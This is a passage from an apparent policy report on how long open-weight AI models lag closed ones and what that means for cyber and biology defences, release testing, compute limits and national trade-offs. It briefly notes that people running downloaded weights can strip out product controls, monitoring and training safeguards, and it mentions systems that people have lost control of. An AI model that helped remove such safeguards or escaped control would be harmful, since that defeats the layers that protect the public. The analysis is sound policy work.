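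### How the measures depend on one another

Extra time is worth only as much as defenders achieve in it. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a chosen defender has protection in place before a sophisticated attacker finds a substitute and before public release:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

- μ is the rate at which defenders finish, so 1/μ is their average time in years.
- λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute.
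- τ is the time until public release in years, or here until an equivalent open-weight model appears.

The table uses Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 a year for attackers. It compares the average time Commey assumes for defenders, 4.8 months, with a faster time of one month.

| Average time to deploy the defence | Lag of six months | Lag of six weeks | No lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 60% | 24% | 0% |
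| One month | 93% | 72% | 0% |

A defender who needs one month to deploy defences does better with six weeks' warning than one who needs 4.8 months does with six months' warning. Faster deployment can therefore make up for losing much of the lag, but not all of it.

The same formula shows the value of compute limits. If training methods become ten times as efficient each year, halving an open-weight developer's training compute delays it by about 3.6 months. Adding that delay to a six-week lag raises the slower defender's chance from 24% to 55%. But if nobody is deploying a defence, μ is zero and the chance stays at zero however long the delay. Compute limits have to start well before a capability appears, since a developer may already have the chips it needs.

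Release limits depend on tests and on someone having the power to act on the results. Retraining a model for misuse and testing it again may take a month. If officials start only when a developer announces publication in two weeks, the weights will be public before the tests are finished. A rule should therefore forbid publication until the tests are complete instead of giving testers a fixed number of days.

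Restrictions can also take useful tools from defenders. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, the study of the economics of software flaws, bases its near-term case for open-weight models mostly on smaller jobs, such as sorting possible flaws, drafting fixes and examining private code that a company can't send to an outside service. Older models can often do these jobs, so a delay of some months does defenders fairly little harm if those models remain available.

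Resilience works whichever model an attacker uses, but society needs much more of it once the weights are public. *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes four layers of defence: training, controls on the product, monitoring after release, and the resilience of society. If each layer independently stopped half of all attempts, one attempt in 16 would succeed. People who run downloaded weights can leave out the product controls and most of the monitoring. Without those two layers, one attempt in four would succeed. Resilience would then have to stop seven-eighths of the attempts that reach it to restore the original protection, and more if attackers also removed the safeguards added in training.

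Some threats remain however much a government invests in resilience. Governments still have to deter hostile states, according to the analysis covered by ScholarPeer. Better patching and respirators would do little against a system that people have lost control of. For these threats, planners need intelligence work, strict security around unreleased models, and tests of whether a model can operate on its own.

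### Signs that the plan should change

Planners should decide in advance what evidence would move them from one row of the plan to another. The numbers in this table are suggestions.

| Sign | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| Two independent testers find that an open-weight model beats every closed model on an unpublished test of a dangerous skill | Plan for no lag in that skill |
| Two leading open-weight releases in a row are within six weeks of the closed frontier in that skill | Plan for a lag of six weeks |
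| A frontier developer publishes its strongest weights, or somebody steals them | Plan for no lag immediately |
| Running a capable open-weight model becomes much cheaper | Expect more attackers, and protect small organisations sooner |
| A promised defence misses its completion date | Reconsider every release decision that relied on it |
| Two leading releases in a row are at least six months behind in that skill | Return to the six-month plan for that skill |

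By early December 2026, neither of the first two signs had clearly appeared. GLM-5.3's narrow lead on CyberGym, a nearly saturated public test, would not count as one. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Another 31-day drop would put the next release less than six weeks behind on that index, but planners would still have to check each dangerous skill separately.

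Trend lines are less reliable than repeated releases. In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) projected from the shrinking lag on one general index that it would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin doubted this result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) contains figures that suggest a later date. It estimates that closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can, a lag of about 4.4 months. The length of task doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up after

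log₂(1.74) / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months.

That is a reason to prepare for a lag of zero in 2027, but not to assume it will happen. Mozilla also finds that the gap resets with every release cycle, which is why the table requires two releases in a row. It requires only one theft or surprise publication, because nobody could reverse it.

The signs about cost and unfinished defences are based on Commey's work, which calls for such events to reopen a release decision without waiting for the next model. At advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated break-in cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is weaker at hacking. If a model as strong as GLM-5.2 became as cheap as V4-Pro, attackers could make almost 40 times as many attempts for the same money.

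A planner can use these signs only for skills that somebody measures regularly. CAISI has compared several open-weight models with closed ones at hacking, but it did not check whether GLM-5.2's answers to its biology questions were correct. Until governments have regular biology tests that check for correct answers, they should plan for no lag in that field.

### Choices that evidence can't settle

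Even if everyone accepted the same measurements, some disagreements would remain, including over what to do when a test gives no clear answer. Özcan and colleagues would withhold a model unless someone can show it is safe to release, while Thinking Machines would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The same uncertain result could therefore lead to a closed model under the first rule and a fairly open one under the second.

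People also differ over how much guaranteed benefit they would give up to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. Commey's model takes the value of avoiding a catastrophe as an input, so it can't determine what that value should be. When Commey widened the range of assumptions, the share of cases in which permanent control was the best policy rose from 7.7% to 32.3%.

Countries face a similar trade-off between independence and misuse. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) presents open-weight models as a hedge against a foreign government cutting off access to closed ones, as happened with Fable and Mythos in June. Adversaries can also download these open-weight models. Evidence can help estimate both risks, but a country still has to decide how much extra misuse it would accept in exchange for independence.

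Governments must also decide whose safety counts. A release might be tolerable for a country with automatic updates and full stockpiles but dangerous for a neighbour with neither. If a developer judges the release by the better-defended country, people in the other country bear a risk they had no say in. Waiting until every country is ready would deny many people a useful model, perhaps for years. Wealthy governments could shorten that wait by paying for other countries' defences, but they would have to decide how much they owe people abroad.
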